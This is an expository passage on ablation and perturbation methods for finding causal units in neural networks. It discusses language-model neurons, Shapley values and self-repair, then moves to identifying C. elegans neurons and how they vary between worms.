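A thousand prompts take about 70 hours. If each prompt has 20 tokens and the experimenter perturbs each neuron separately at each token, the same prompts take 58 days. Larger models take longer because they have more neurons and run more slowly.

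The gradient shortcut takes about as much computing as four forward passes per prompt, because a backward pass takes roughly twice as long as a forward one. On the same assumptions, all 250,880 estimates for one prompt take about 4 milliseconds. It makes sense to estimate every effect this way and then make real replacements for the neurons that rank highest. Han and colleagues did this with the top 0.1 per cent. In the smaller model here, that would be 251 neurons, and replacing them would take a quarter of a second.

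Ablating the neurons at the top of the list shows which effects the shortcut overestimated, but it can't reveal neurons ranked too low, such as saturated ones, because they are not tested. Ablating a random sample from the rest of the list would show how often the shortcut underestimates a neuron's effect, although many of the effects in that sample will be tiny.

### Neurons for single Sudoku cells

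Kniazev and Fijalkow (2026), in *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*, report one of the cleanest single-unit results so far. They trained an eight-layer transformer on step-by-step solutions to 2.7 million Sudoku puzzles. The model completes 97.5 per cent of new grids correctly. Each token is a placement, such as a 9 in row 3, column 5, so the model has a separate logit for each digit in each of the 81 cells.

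In the last MLP they looked for neurons whose activity jumps when a cell has only one possible digit left. They found 91, one each for 71 of the cells and two each for the other ten. They then took 1,000 boards on which two cells each had only one possible digit left, and mean-ablated the neuron or neurons for the cell the network was about to fill. The logit for that cell's correct digit fell by 11.4 and its probability by 0.59, while the logit for the other cell rose by 0.66. Because both cells are on the same board in the same run, general damage to the network can't explain the result.

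Each of these neurons raises all nine digits in its cell by almost the same amount, so it does not pick the right one. The earlier layers determine the digit, and before the last MLP the right digit already leads the other eight in 98.8 per cent of cases. The neuron then raises the whole cell above its rivals. An experimenter who had measured the logit difference between the right digit and a wrong one in the same cell would have seen almost no effect and dismissed the neuron.

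These neurons are also unusually easy to study because no later layer can cancel or amplify their effects, so their effective function is nearly the same as their local one. The effects were smaller in the middle of the network. When Kniazev and Fijalkow mean-ablated three attention heads there, the logits of illegal placements rose by 0.94 to 1.69 in the part of the grid that each head deals with, and fell slightly in a comparable part elsewhere.

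### Name features in GPT-2

Results from a general language model are messier. *From Correlation to Cause* (Munigety, 2026) tests GPT-2 small on prompts in which two people, say Carol and Tom, go somewhere together and Tom then gives something to someone. The prompt stops just before the recipient's name, which should be "Carol". GPT-2 small gets this right, with an average logit difference of about 3.7 between the two names.

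Munigety used 2,000 such prompts to train an SAE with 1,024 features on the last token's residual stream, taken before layer 9's heads and neurons or close to that point.

Each of the 16 names in the prompts had at least one feature that was strongly active when that name was the right answer and nearly inactive when it was the wrong one.

Removing a name's feature lowered the logit difference by an average of 0.67, less than a fifth of the total, on prompts where that name was the answer, and had almost no effect on other prompts. In a later test in the same paper, the average was 0.89. Removing the fifteen most selective features together lowered the average difference from 3.71 to 3.33 and left 98.4 per cent of the answers correct.

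Munigety concludes that the network has redundant routes to the answer. That may well be true, but the fifteen-feature test is weaker evidence for it than it sounds. The ten most selective features belong to ten different names, and each affects only its own name, so most of the removed features would have contributed little to any given prompt. Accuracy was also 98.4 per cent after the removal of just one feature, so it is an insensitive measure here.

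The most selective features were not the most influential. Sid's feature was 321 times as active when Sid was the right answer as when he was the wrong one, yet removing it had an effect of only 0.34 logits. Jane's feature had a ratio of 19, and removing it had an effect of 1.16 logits. Ten features are too few to establish a general trend, but they show that measuring activity can't replace perturbation when choosing units. When Munigety reworded the prompts, the features remained almost as active, but the average effect of removing one fell from 0.89 to 0.42 logits, so an effect size measured with one sentence pattern may not hold for another.

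The results for attention heads were more consistent across prompts. For these, Munigety restored activity rather than removing it, by running a prompt with different names and copying in one head's activity from the original prompt. Restoring a single head in layer 9 recovered the whole logit difference, and it did nearly as well with the reworded prompts. Restoring a unit tests whether its activity is enough to change the answer, while removing it tests whether the network can produce the answer without it, so the two experiments can give different results.

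### A few neurons that everything needs

At the other extreme, Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, destroyed the language ability of 21 models by zeroing between 3 and 45 neurons in each. They added random noise to a short text 100 times, ranked the neurons by how much their activity changed, and zeroed them in order, starting with those that changed most, until the model's perplexity had risen at least tenfold. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, and a perplexity of 10 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens.

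Zeroing three neurons in Qwen2.5-72B, a model with 72 billion weights, raised its perplexity from 10 to about 22,400. Zeroing three in Gemma-7B raised its perplexity by more than 20 orders of magnitude. The paper's abstract mistakenly gives the Gemma-7B figure for Qwen2.5-72B. After such zeroing, three of the largest models scored zero on all seven benchmarks.

Testing neurons one at a time would have missed the joint effect of four critical neurons in Llama-3.2-1B. Zeroing any one of them raises the model's perplexity from 17.9 to at most 18.5, and zeroing any three raises it to at most 24.9, but zeroing all four raises it to about 1.6 million.

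The experiment doesn't establish that these neurons carry the model's language ability. Qin and colleagues set the neurons' activity to zero, and zeroing a unit with large, nearly constant activity could cause the same collapse even if the unit carried almost no information about the text. They argue against this explanation by showing that the collapse is the same at three levels of numerical precision. That rules out rounding errors, but a large constant would still be large at any precision. Replacing each neuron's activity with its mean would be a better test.

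These units are also not quite the MLP neurons of the earlier sections. Qin and colleagues count 1.1 billion neurons in the 72-billion-parameter model, but each MLP neuron has thousands of weights of its own, so the model cannot contain that many. Most of the critical units are in the step that converts the MLP neurons' activity into the MLP's output. The finding that a few units are indispensable looks solid because it recurs in all 21 models, but it is still unclear what those units do.

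### The microprocessor

*Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) is a well-known warning from neuroscience about the gap between showing that a part is needed and knowing what it does. Konrad Kording, who later made the case for the worm programme with Boyden, worked with Eric Jonas to apply the standard methods of neuroscience to a simulation of the MOS 6502, the chip in the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, the Atari games console. Engineers know exactly how the chip works, so the researchers could compare what the methods revealed with the truth.

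Jonas and Kording treated three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's behaviours. They disabled each of the 3,510 transistors in turn and checked whether each game still drew its first frame.

| Effect of disabling the transistor | Transistors |
|---|---|
| All three games still start | 1,565 |
| One game fails | 186 |
| Two games fail | 200 |
| All three games fail | 1,560 |

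(The published counts add up to 3,511, one too many.)

A neuroscientist who found 186 brain cells like those in the second row might conclude that they were Donkey Kong cells. Jonas and Kording call that conclusion "grossly misleading", because no transistor in the chip is specific to a game. Transistors form simple circuits such as adders, and every program uses the same ones. Suppose that one transistor helps to carry a 1 from the fourth binary digit to the fifth, and that only Donkey Kong happens to need that carry before its first frame. Disabling the transistor will stop Donkey Kong and leave the other games running. The result is correct and repeatable, but it describes the sums that Donkey Kong does at the start, not the transistor's function. With a fourth game, the pattern of failures might look quite different.

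The other rows are no more informative about function. The 1,560 transistors that every game needs could be doing almost anything, much like the critical neurons in language models. The 1,565 with no effect may be idle while these games start up. The choice of replacement matters here too. Jonas and Kording say they removed transistors, but they forced each one to stay on, so a transistor that would have been on anyway could show no effect. Forcing them off might have produced different counts.

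Some neuroscientists reject the comparison. In Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain*, Terrence Sejnowski of the Salk Institute calls it "provocative, but misleading", and the article notes that brains vary in their responses and have far more redundancy than a chip. A transformer is like a chip in that it gives the same logits for the same text every time, but it is more like a brain in that its parts were arranged by training rather than by an engineer, and it can have a good deal of redundancy. In all three, a part can be needed for a task without that task being its particular job.

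### Finer tasks and better predictions

Jonas and Kording suggest controlling exactly which code the chip runs, because a game uses most of the chip at once and its failure reveals little about any one part. If the chip repeated one arithmetic operation, the transistors whose loss spoiled the answer would be the ones that do arithmetic. Narrowing the question has some theoretical support. In *A Minimal Intervention Definition of Reverse Engineering a Neural Circuit*, Gurushankar and Grover (2021) prove that, under certain assumptions, no general procedure can reverse engineer every system. But they give examples where reverse engineering is possible once the experimenter states which inputs should lead to which outputs.

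This kind of control is easy with a language model because the experimenter writes the text, and a minimal pair can hold almost everything constant except one operation. Han and colleagues wrote or adapted such pairs for 46 tasks in language and in formal, physical and social reasoning. One pair is 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. When they replaced the activity of the top 0.1 per cent of neurons for one task, accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 per cent on other tasks of the same kind and by 2.5 per cent on tasks of a different kind. Comparing games on a chip would be unlikely to produce so clear a separation.

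Even so, "needed for arithmetic" is a label taken from the task. It narrows down where to look but doesn't establish whether a neuron stores a digit, carries a 1 or recognises a plus sign. Hu and colleagues call this the difference between causal relevance and causal role. To establish a unit's role, they recommend stating the operation it is supposed to perform, then predicting what else should change, where, and what should stay the same. The Sudoku neurons met every prediction in a test of this kind. If a neuron lifts one whole cell, ablating it should lower that cell and leave the other unchanged, and its output pattern should favour all nine digits equally.

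Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, draw a different lesson from the microprocessor. They blame disabling one part at a time, which can miss a unit when another can take over its work, and they argue for perturbing units in combination. Perturbing combinations would have exposed the four critical neurons in Llama-3.2-1B. It would not have solved the problem of the Donkey Kong transistor, because being needed by only one game does not make a group of transistors a circuit for that game, just as it does not for a single transistor.

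## Perturbing units in combination

Single ablations can mislead even when there are only two units. Let their activities be a and b, both equal to 1, and let the output be max(a, b), the larger of the two. Ablating either unit by setting its activity to zero leaves the output at 1, but ablating both reduces it to 0. A complete list of single-unit effects would contain two zeros, and anyone relying on it would wrongly conclude that neither unit matters.

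The interaction of two units is the part of their joint effect that the single effects do not predict:

interaction = joint effect − effect of a − effect of b

Here, "effect" means the fall in the output. The table compares max(a, b) with min(a, b) and with the average of a and b.

| Output, with a = b = 1 | Ablate a | Ablate b | Ablate both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| max(a, b) | 0 | 0 | 1 | +1 |
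| min(a, b) | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| (a + b)/2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |

The units in the max row can substitute for each other, while in the min row losing any one unit does all the damage. The effects of perturbing units one at a time predict the effect of perturbing them together only for the average.

Researchers use "redundancy" for both the max row and the min row. Fakhar and Hilgetag use it for spares, as in the max row. *Empirical Margin Sensitivity* (2026), a study of medical language models, uses it when a joint effect is smaller than the sum of the separate effects, as in the min row. In one model, AlphaMed-8B, ablating important attention heads and MLP neurons together had an effect 24 per cent smaller than that sum. This doesn't show that either could replace the other, because the same shortfall would appear if the heads passed information to the neurons.

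When more than two units are perturbed, their joint effect also includes interactions among groups of three or more. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) reports an example from GPT-2 small, on the task of naming who receives a gift. Ablating all 144 attention heads lowered the logit difference by 3.7. Ablating only the 26 heads that earlier research had identified as the task's circuit lowered it by more, so ablating the other 118 as well partly restored the logit difference.

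### The Shapley value

The Shapley value, from game theory, gives each unit one score that takes combinations into account. If we ablate every unit and then restore them one at a time, each unit's contribution is the change in the output when it is restored. Its Shapley value is the average of that contribution over all possible orders. For max(a, b), whichever unit is restored first adds 1 and the other adds nothing. Each unit comes first in half of the orders, so each has a value of 0.5.

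The units' Shapley values add up to the difference between the intact output and the output with every unit ablated, so each value is easy to read as a unit's share of that difference. But the values don't show what kind of relationship the units have. Both units have a Shapley value of 0.5 in all three rows of the table, so the interaction is still needed to tell whether one unit can take over from the other.

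A network with n units has 2ⁿ possible combinations, so researchers estimate Shapley values from a random sample of orders. In the max example, a unit's contribution is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so its standard deviation is 0.5. The standard error is then 0.05 after 100 orders and about 0.016 after 1,000.

The network in the previous section has 250,880 neurons. One order takes one forward pass per neuron, so 1,000 orders take about 70 hours per prompt at 1,000 passes a second. That may be practical, but a large share of the network is missing for most of each order, and a language model probably produces nonsense when that much is removed. The average would then mostly describe broken networks. It seems more useful to calculate Shapley values for a few hundred chosen units and leave the rest of the network intact.

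### A Space Invaders player with 19 neurons

Fakhar and Hilgetag compared single ablations with Shapley values in a network small enough to understand afterwards. They evolved a 19-neuron network to play the arcade game Space Invaders. It receives 12 numbers that summarise two frames of the game and chooses one of six actions. Its average score was 337, compared with 148 for random play and 1,652 for a human player, so it had learned something but played poorly.

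They ablated each neuron and each connection separately, with 512 samples for each. They then estimated Shapley values from 1,000 random orders.

In the single ablations, removing neuron 0 and all 11 of its connections made almost no difference. Yet cutting just one of those connections, from neuron 0 to itself, did more damage than cutting any other single connection.

Neuron 0 is the output for "no action". Input neuron −4 drives it, while its connection to itself inhibits it. Without the self-connection, neuron 0 overrides the other actions, so the player stops moving and gets shot. If the experimenter also cuts the connection from neuron −4, nothing drives neuron 0 and the player recovers. Neuroscientists have seen a similar pattern in animals and people, called the Sprague effect, in which a second brain lesion restores a behaviour that the first one disrupted.

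Neuron 0 and its self-connection had the highest Shapley values, and the connection from neuron −4 had a negative value. Fakhar and Hilgetag conclude that single ablations are biased. That is too harsh in one respect, because a single ablation correctly shows that the intact network would lose almost nothing without neuron 0. The Shapley value instead measures the neuron's average contribution across many damaged versions of the network.

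The researchers solved the puzzle by testing pairs of connections and then watching the neurons' activity during play. To find the pair, they estimated the interactions from 100 orders instead of 1,000 and looked only at interactions more than two standard deviations from the mean, a cut-off they call arbitrary. They also point out that you cannot tell what a unit computes from its Shapley value. A follow-up by Fakhar, Dixit and colleagues (2024), *Downstream network transformations dissociate neural activity from causal functional contributions*, extends the method to contributions that change over time.

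### A hundred neurons in a reasoning model

The effect of perturbing a single unit can also be too small to measure. Mishra (2026), in *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models*, tried to find which parts of small language models matter most for reasoning, to learn which parts engineers can safely remove. The main neuron experiment tested DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which has 250,880 MLP neurons, on school-level maths problems.

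Mishra measured the average loss on the tokens of the model's written reasoning. The loss on the final answer was a poor measure, because the model had usually stated the answer already in its reasoning and could almost copy it. When Mishra removed the attention heads that seemed least important for the answer tokens, the model's accuracy was 27.6 percentage points lower than when Mishra removed those that seemed least important for the reasoning tokens.

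Ablating one neuron changed the loss by a median of 0.000024. Mishra made perturbations about as large as rounding errors and estimated that the smallest detectable change was 0.0001, roughly four times the median effect. Rankings of single neurons from two halves of the data had a correlation of only 0.06, which rose to 0.37 for groups of 30 neurons and 0.78 for groups of 100.

Mishra then ablated 50 groups of 100 neurons and compared each group's joint effect on the loss with the sum of its members' single effects. The sum was negative for all 50 groups, which predicted that ablating them would lower the loss, but ablating the whole group raised the loss in 45 cases. The joint effect was typically about a tenth as large as the sum in magnitude.

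Mishra concludes that the neurons' effects cancel, which may be true, but the experiment doesn't rule out a small, consistent measurement error. If rounding made every reading 0.00002 too low, the sum of 100 readings would be 0.002 too low, while the single reading for the whole group would be only 0.00002 too low. Purely random errors would make about half of the sums positive, but all 50 were negative, which suggests a systematic cause in either the neurons or the measurements. Mishra ran the models in a 16-bit number format that keeps only two or three significant digits. Repeating the test at higher precision would make smaller effects measurable and might settle the question.

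A ranking of single neurons can be too noisy to trust for any particular neuron but still identify a group that matters. Mishra's single-neuron scores, calculated with the gradient shortcut, had a correlation of only 0.65 with the effects of real ablations. Yet ablating the top-scoring 1 per cent of neurons raised the loss by 0.70, while ablating random groups of between 1 and 10 per cent raised it by no more than 0.085.

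The neuron results cover one family of models, one kind of maths and one measure. That measure is a loss averaged over long stretches of text, which can hide the effects of specialised neurons. The results therefore don't show that the effects of single neurons are unmeasurable on a minimal pair, and in the Sudoku model the effects of one or two neurons were large. The results also don't cover learned features. Mishra could measure attention heads individually, but they are much larger units.

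### Self-repair

Interactions in language models often take the form of self-repair, in which later components partly compensate for an ablated one. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) showed this in *The Hydra Effect*, using a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind. They ablated one layer at a time while the model completed 1,209 factual sentences. In the middle layers, where the effect was strongest, later layers restored about 70 per cent of the lost logit. Some attention layers raised the original answer's logit more than before, and late MLP layers, which normally lower the leading answer's logit, lowered it less.

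One early explanation was dropout, a training technique that randomly switches units off and so might teach a network to cope with damage. McGrath and colleagues ruled it out as a general explanation because their model was trained without dropout.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, then ablated individual heads on ordinary text. They measured repair by comparing a head's direct contribution to the correct token's logit with how much that logit fell when they ablated the head. If the head contributes 0.5 and the logit falls by only 0.2, the rest of the network restores 0.3. The repair was usually partial and varied greatly from token to token.

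Part of that restoration, possibly 30 per cent, may occur without any later head or neuron responding to the ablation. Before a transformer computes its logits, it divides the residual stream by a measure of the stream's size. Ablating a head tends to make the stream smaller, so the division scales up the remaining contributions. Suppose the correct token's logit is 15, the head supplies 0.5 of it, and ablating the head scales up the rest by 2 per cent. The new logit is 14.5 × 1.02 = 14.79, a fall of 0.21 instead of 0.5.

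In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that later units do not detect the damage and react to it, although the word "repair" suggests that they do. They asked four language models whether statements were true or false, and found that in each model one or two neurons accounted for just over half of the preference for the right verdict. They varied the signal in those neurons from normal to fully reversed and measured how the contributions of 81 later units changed.

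Of the 81 units, 68 changed roughly in proportion to the signal, whereas a true backup unit would stay at its usual level until the signal was nearly gone and then switch on. Lines fitted at three signal strengths predicted the contributions at intermediate strengths fairly well, with an R² of 0.65 to 0.91 depending on the model. Ahmad and colleagues call 52 of the 68 units counterweights, meaning that they oppose the signal all the time and stop opposing it when it is removed.

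A counterweight alone can give the sum of single effects the wrong sign. Suppose neuron A adds 10 to a logit and neuron K subtracts 70 per cent of whatever A adds, so the total is 3. Ablating A lowers the logit by 3, and ablating K raises it by 7. These single effects sum to a rise of 4, but ablating both neurons lowers the logit by 3. Counterweights could therefore produce the reversal that Mishra found even if there were no measurement error.

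The evidence for counterweights comes mainly from one task and one token position, and Ahmad and colleagues chose units that promote or suppress words about truth and falsehood. They also found the same pattern in GPT-2 small on the gift-recipient task, where seven of the ten heads they could test fitted a line and all seven were counterweights.

The strength of self-repair also depends on the size of the model. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) used the same kind of task to compare six Pythia models, which differ in size but share their training data. They removed heads that directly contributed 0.5 logits to the difference between the right and wrong names. In the smallest model, with 410 million parameters, the rest of the network restored about 0.55 logits, slightly more than the heads had contributed. In the largest, with 12 billion, it restored only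 about 0.12.

Much of this difference fits the counterweight account. Both models have heads that push down whichever name is leading, but in normal operation these heads take away about 1.1 logits in the small model and 0.2 in the large one. The small model therefore has much more opposition that can be released. A researcher who finds that a head is dispensable in a small model should not assume that a similar head is dispensable in a large one.

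### How many pairs there are

The worm's 302 neurons form about 90,000 ordered pairs, each with one neuron to stimulate and another to record. Stimulating each neuron in turn would cover all of these pairs if every neuron were in view. Stimulating two neurons at once gives 45,451 possible pairs. Haspel and colleagues expect one automated setup to handle 50,000 worms a year, so stimulating every such pair is at least conceivable.

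The number of pairs in an artificial network depends on what counts as a unit. The times below assume one forward pass per pair and 1,000 passes a second.

| Units | Pairs | Time for one prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 144 attention heads in GPT-2 small | 10,296 | 10 seconds |
| 251 highest-ranked neurons | 31,375 | 31 seconds |
| 2,509 groups of 100 neurons | 3.1 million | 52 minutes |
| 250,880 neurons | 31.5 billion | 364 days |

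Testing every set of three neurons would take about 83,000 years.

Researchers can save time by testing only pairs of neurons that each have a large effect alone. *Perturbation Probing* (2026) did this for 184 pairs in Llama-3.2-3B and 43 in Qwen3-4B. The interactions were noisy and showed no consistent correction to the sum of the single effects, so the paper treats that sum as a reasonable first approximation. That may be right for those neurons, but this kind of test can't find pairs in which either neuron can fully compensate for the loss of the other. Perturbing one neuron of such a pair has no effect, so the pair is never selected for testing.

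Restoring units as well as removing them is a better way to find spare units than removal alone. Suppose both units in the max example are at 1 on the original prompt and at 0 on an altered one. Copying either unit's altered value into the original run leaves the output at 1, but copying its original value into the altered run raises the output from 0 to 1. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that the difference between these two effects is the interaction between the unit and everything else that differs between the prompts. Measuring this interaction for all 250,880 neurons takes about eight minutes per pair of prompts and shows which neurons have interactions, but not which units they interact with.

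These interactions are usually smaller when the two prompts are more alike. In GPT-2 small, removing heads and restoring them ranked the heads almost identically (correlation 0.996) when the prompts differed only in whether a word was singular or plural. The correlation was 0.51 on the gift-recipient task, where the prompts were less alike. Close minimal pairs therefore make single-unit results more dependable but make spares harder to find.

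Another way to narrow the search is to use the weights. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (Wang, 2026) scores every pair of components in which the later one could read what the earlier one writes to the residual stream. For two neurons, the score measures how closely the pattern the earlier one adds matches the pattern the later one responds to. Scoring all 630 million candidate pairs in GPT-2 small takes 15 seconds. This should help to find chains and counterweights. Ahmad and colleagues found that a similar score partly predicted how strongly their units were coupled. But spares may have no connection with each other. In the max example, the two units share only the part of the network that reads them both.

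### Random combinations

An experimenter can avoid choosing pairs by ablating a random set of units in each run. A set of 100 units contains 4,950 pairs, so each run provides a little evidence about thousands of interactions. The experimenter can then estimate a pair's interaction by comparing runs that ablated both units, only one, or neither. The other ablations add noise, so this method works best when only a few interactions are large.

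In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) use random combinations of perturbations to find units in the first place. They split the weight matrices of a small language model into simple components, of which about 10,000 are in use. A helper network predicts which components the model needs for each token, with an average of 205 per token. During training, they simultaneously weaken the other components by random amounts and adjust the components so that the model's output changes as little as possible.

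Randomly masking the supposedly unnecessary components is a stricter test than removing them all together. If two components push the output equally hard in opposite directions, removing both changes nothing. Random masking will usually weaken one more than the other, which changes the output and shows that both matter. It is less informative about components that can substitute for each other, because protecting one of them is enough to preserve the output, and training rewards the helper network for protecting as few components as possible.

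The intact model's loss was 2.71, and random masking raised it only to 2.84. Bushnaq and colleagues then used gradients to search for the most damaging masks. After 20 steps, the model's text still made some sense, but after 160 steps its predictions bore little relation to the original ones. Random sampling shows roughly what a typical combination does, but it can easily miss a rare one that ruins the output.

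In the worm, the plan by Haspel and colleagues to give each neuron a 1 in 150 chance of making the light-sensitive protein leaves the choice of combinations to genetics. About 13 per cent of worms will have no light-sensitive neurons, 72 per cent will have one to three, and the other 15 per cent or so will have more. (The proposal gives roughly 80 per cent for the middle group, which is a little too high.)

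Among 50,000 such worms, about 333 would have the protein in any given neuron, but only about two would have it in both members of any given pair. The design therefore measures the effects of single neurons much better than interactions between them. Raising each neuron's chance of having the protein to 1 in 10 would provide about 500 worms for each pair, but each flash would activate about 30 neurons, a tenth of the nervous system, and probably push the worm into a state it never normally enters.

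An experimenter can apply a million random masks to the same network, but a worm keeps the same light-sensitive neurons throughout the experiment, so nearly every combination comes from a different animal. With only two worms per pair of neurons, an ordinary difference between individuals could look like an interaction between them.

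## Pooling data from different worms

No single worm can be recorded for long enough to produce the whole map. Randi and colleagues recorded each worm for at most 40 minutes, but stimulating every head neuron once at their pace would take 94 minutes, and a single response is too noisy to rely on. Haspel and colleagues therefore plan to record 900 worms for 1,000 seconds each. The wiring data usually come from other worms, because an electron microscope can only map the wiring of a dead worm. Experimenters could record a worm first and map its wiring afterwards, but Zanichelli and colleagues call datasets that combine the activity and wiring of one individual "exceptionally rare".

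Pooling data from many worms depends on identifying the same neurons in each worm and on how similar those neurons are from one worm to the next. Researchers have made a lot of progress on identifying neurons, but the similarity between worms looks weaker than most of them assumed until recently.

### Naming a neuron

A worm neuron gets its name from its place in the cell lineage. An experimenter looking at an adult worm did not see the cell divisions that produced the neuron, so they have to infer its name from the microscope image.

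A neuron's position helps identify it but isn't enough on its own. The cell bodies lie in 11 clusters called ganglia, the largest with about 30 neurons. Each ganglion contains the same neurons in every worm, but their arrangement varies. *NeuroPAL* (Yemini, Lin and colleagues, 2021) shows a worm in which the left-right pair OLLL and OLLR should be level, but one lies further forward.

Neurons also differ in which genes are active. Anatomists sort the 302 neurons into 118 classes, and *Molecular topography of an entire nervous system* (2021) reports gene activity for every type. The NeuroPAL strain makes some of these differences visible with 41 reporters, pieces of DNA that each produce fluorescent protein only in certain neurons. Yemini and colleagues chose them by trial and error from 133 candidates.

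One fluorescent protein marks every neuron. Three others, which the software displays as red, green and blue, appear in amounts that depend on which genes the neuron expresses. If an observer can distinguish four levels of each, there are 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 possible colours, more than enough for the 30 neurons of a large ganglion. The observer finds the ganglion, then matches each neuron's colour and position to a reference map. None of the four proteins emits green light, so the calcium indicator can use green.

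Because the colours depend on gene activity, a mutation can change them. In worms without a working *pag-3* gene, the neuron AVE gains blue, PVR loses its green, and two classes of motor neuron lose their usual colours. Anyone who compares mutants with ordinary worms should first check that the colours still identify the same cells.

### How well software can do it

A trained person needs three to five hours to name the neurons in one worm, according to *Deep neural networks to register and annotate cells* (Atanas, Lu and colleagues, 2026). Naming them in 900 worms would take 2,700 to 4,500 hours, so the plan needs software.

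Yemini and colleagues wrote a program that compares each neuron's colour and position with averages from ten worms. In *Unifying community-wide whole-brain imaging datasets enables robust automated neuron identification*, Sprague, Rusch and colleagues (2024) then tested it on recordings from five laboratories. They also tested CRF_ID, which uses the distances and angles between neurons as well. They adjusted the colours in all the recordings to a common standard and retrained both programs on the combined data. Atanas and colleagues trained two neural networks. They trained AutoCellLabeler on 81 images that people had labelled, while CellDiscoveryNet learns to match neurons between worms without human labels.

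| Program | Source of test worms | Accuracy (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| NeuroPAL software | Same laboratory | 86 in the head, 94 in the tail |
| NeuroPAL software, position only | Same laboratory | 50 in the head, 68 in the tail |
| NeuroPAL software | Five laboratories | 41 |
| NeuroPAL software, retrained | Five laboratories | 62 |
| CRF_ID, retrained | Five laboratories | 74 |
| AutoCellLabeler, confident labels | Same laboratory | 98 |
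| CellDiscoveryNet | Same laboratory | 93 |

The fall from 86 to 41 per cent shows the risk of pooling recordings from several laboratories. Their microscopes and settings differ, so the same neuron can appear in different colours. The figures for the two neural networks don't show how well they would handle these differences.

Accuracy also depends on which neurons are counted. Sprague and colleagues found that programs did better on recordings in which people had named fewer neurons, presumably because people had named only the easy ones. In some of the poorer recordings, experts could confidently name only 30 to 50 per cent of neurons. AutoCellLabeler's 98 per cent accuracy counts only neurons that both the network and a person labelled confidently. The network confidently labelled 119 neurons per worm, while people labelled 83. When other people labelled a sample of neurons again, the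 network's labels matched their confident ones between 86 and 92 per cent of the time. People matched earlier human labels 92 per cent of the time, so the network seems about as reliable as a person working quickly.

Naming errors matter more in an atlas of neuron pairs, because an entry is correct only if both neurons are named correctly. If the errors are independent, 98 per cent accuracy gives 96 per cent correct pairs (0.98²), while 74 per cent accuracy gives 55 per cent.

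The hardest neurons to name are in the ventral ganglion, where the cells are crowded and their positions vary. The original NeuroPAL software named only half of them correctly. People also tend to leave neurons in the nearby retrovesicular ganglion unnamed. In half of its few mistakes, AutoCellLabeler either mistook a gut granule for the neuron RMG or confused the upper and lower members of the classes IL1 and IL2.

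An experimenter can discard neurons that nobody can name, as Haspel and colleagues say, but the same neurons will tend to be missing from every worm. When Kinger and colleagues pooled recordings from 21 worms, only 80 neurons appeared in at least 15 of them, the minimum they required. They kept about 20 neurons only by merging upper and lower types, such as RMDD and RMDV, which their wiring diagram did not separate. Merging adds data, but it assumes that the merged neurons do the same thing.

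### The same neuron in different worms

A correctly identified neuron can still function differently in different worms. The left and right AWC neurons respond differently to certain odours, and which side takes which role varies at random from worm to worm. Averaging the left AWC neuron across worms would therefore mix two kinds of response. NeuroPAL's colours distinguish the two roles, so an experimenter can pool AWC data by role instead of by side, but most differences between worms have no such marker.

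The best measurements of variation concern wiring. In *Connectomes across development reveal principles of brain maturation* (2021), Witvliet, Mulcahy and colleagues mapped the brains of eight genetically identical hermaphrodites of different ages, from hatching to adulthood, all raised in the same conditions. They counted two cells as connected if at least one chemical synapse joined them. In the adults, about 43 per cent of connections were stable, meaning they were present from birth and kept their relative strength. Another 14 per cent changed with age in a consistent way. The remaining 43 per cent followed no consistent trend and were missing from at least one worm, so they were classed as variable.

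The variable connections were mostly weak, averaging 1.4 synapses each compared with 6.6 for stable ones, and they made up only 16 per cent of all synapses. A model that weights connections by synapse count will therefore vary much less between worms than a list of which neurons connect. Some of the wired pairs of neurons that showed no response in the atlas may have had only variable connections.

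The outputs of motor neurons also varied least, and those of modulatory neurons, which release peptides and similar molecules into the surrounding fluid, varied most. Witvliet and colleagues suggest that modulatory neurons may not need precisely placed synapses, in which case differences in their wiring may matter less than differences elsewhere. Only two of the eight worms were adults, though, so there was little chance to compare worms of the same age.

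*A multi-scale brain map derived from whole-brain volumetric reconstructions* (Brittin, Cook, Hall and colleagues, 2021) compared two worms and found that only around half of their wiring was similar (reported in Medical Xpress, 2021). One worm was an adult and the other a fourth-stage larva (OpenWorm's summary, *Brittin et al. 2021*), so age may account for some of the difference. Two worms are too few to estimate how much connections vary across a population, but the result is close to the one from the eight brains.

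Variation in wiring need not produce variation in function, so researchers also need to compare activity and behaviour. Haspel and colleagues cite *Brain-wide representations of behavior* (Atanas and colleagues, 2023) as evidence that neuronal encoding, the link between a neuron's activity and what the worm is doing, differs between individuals. They cite Stern, Kirst and Bargmann (2017) for differences in behaviour. They give no figures for the size of either effect. The size matters a great deal because if a neuron were active during forward crawling in half of all worms and during backward crawling in the rest, the average would show no link with direction.

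There is also evidence that function is partly conserved. Yemini and colleagues exposed worms to salt and two odours, and found that each stimulus produced a similar pattern of correlated activity across individuals. In the atlas, the responses for a given pair of neurons varied between trials and animals and sometimes changed sign, but they still resembled each other more than they resembled the responses for other pairs. The model that Creamer, Leifer and Pillow fitted to the same data also predicted responses in worms left out of the fitting. Pooled data therefore contain useful information about a new worm, but these results don't establish that a single set of average parameters describes any worm accurately.

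### From one simulated worm to a population

Haspel and colleagues revised their proposal to reflect this evidence. In an earlier version, they called for a single "digital twin" that responds to stimulation as the real nervous system does, and noted that variation in wiring and encoding suggested "a role for individuality". In the later version, they added the evidence on behaviour and wrote that variation "compels addressing variabilities when conducting simulations". They also replaced the single twin with a cohort of perhaps 1,000 simulated worms, whose responses should match those of a cohort of real worms.

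The change is only partial. The earlier version already called for a model that includes measured variation, and both versions assume "little structured natural variability". Much depends on that assumption if "structured" means that properties vary together from worm to worm.

### Why an average worm can fail

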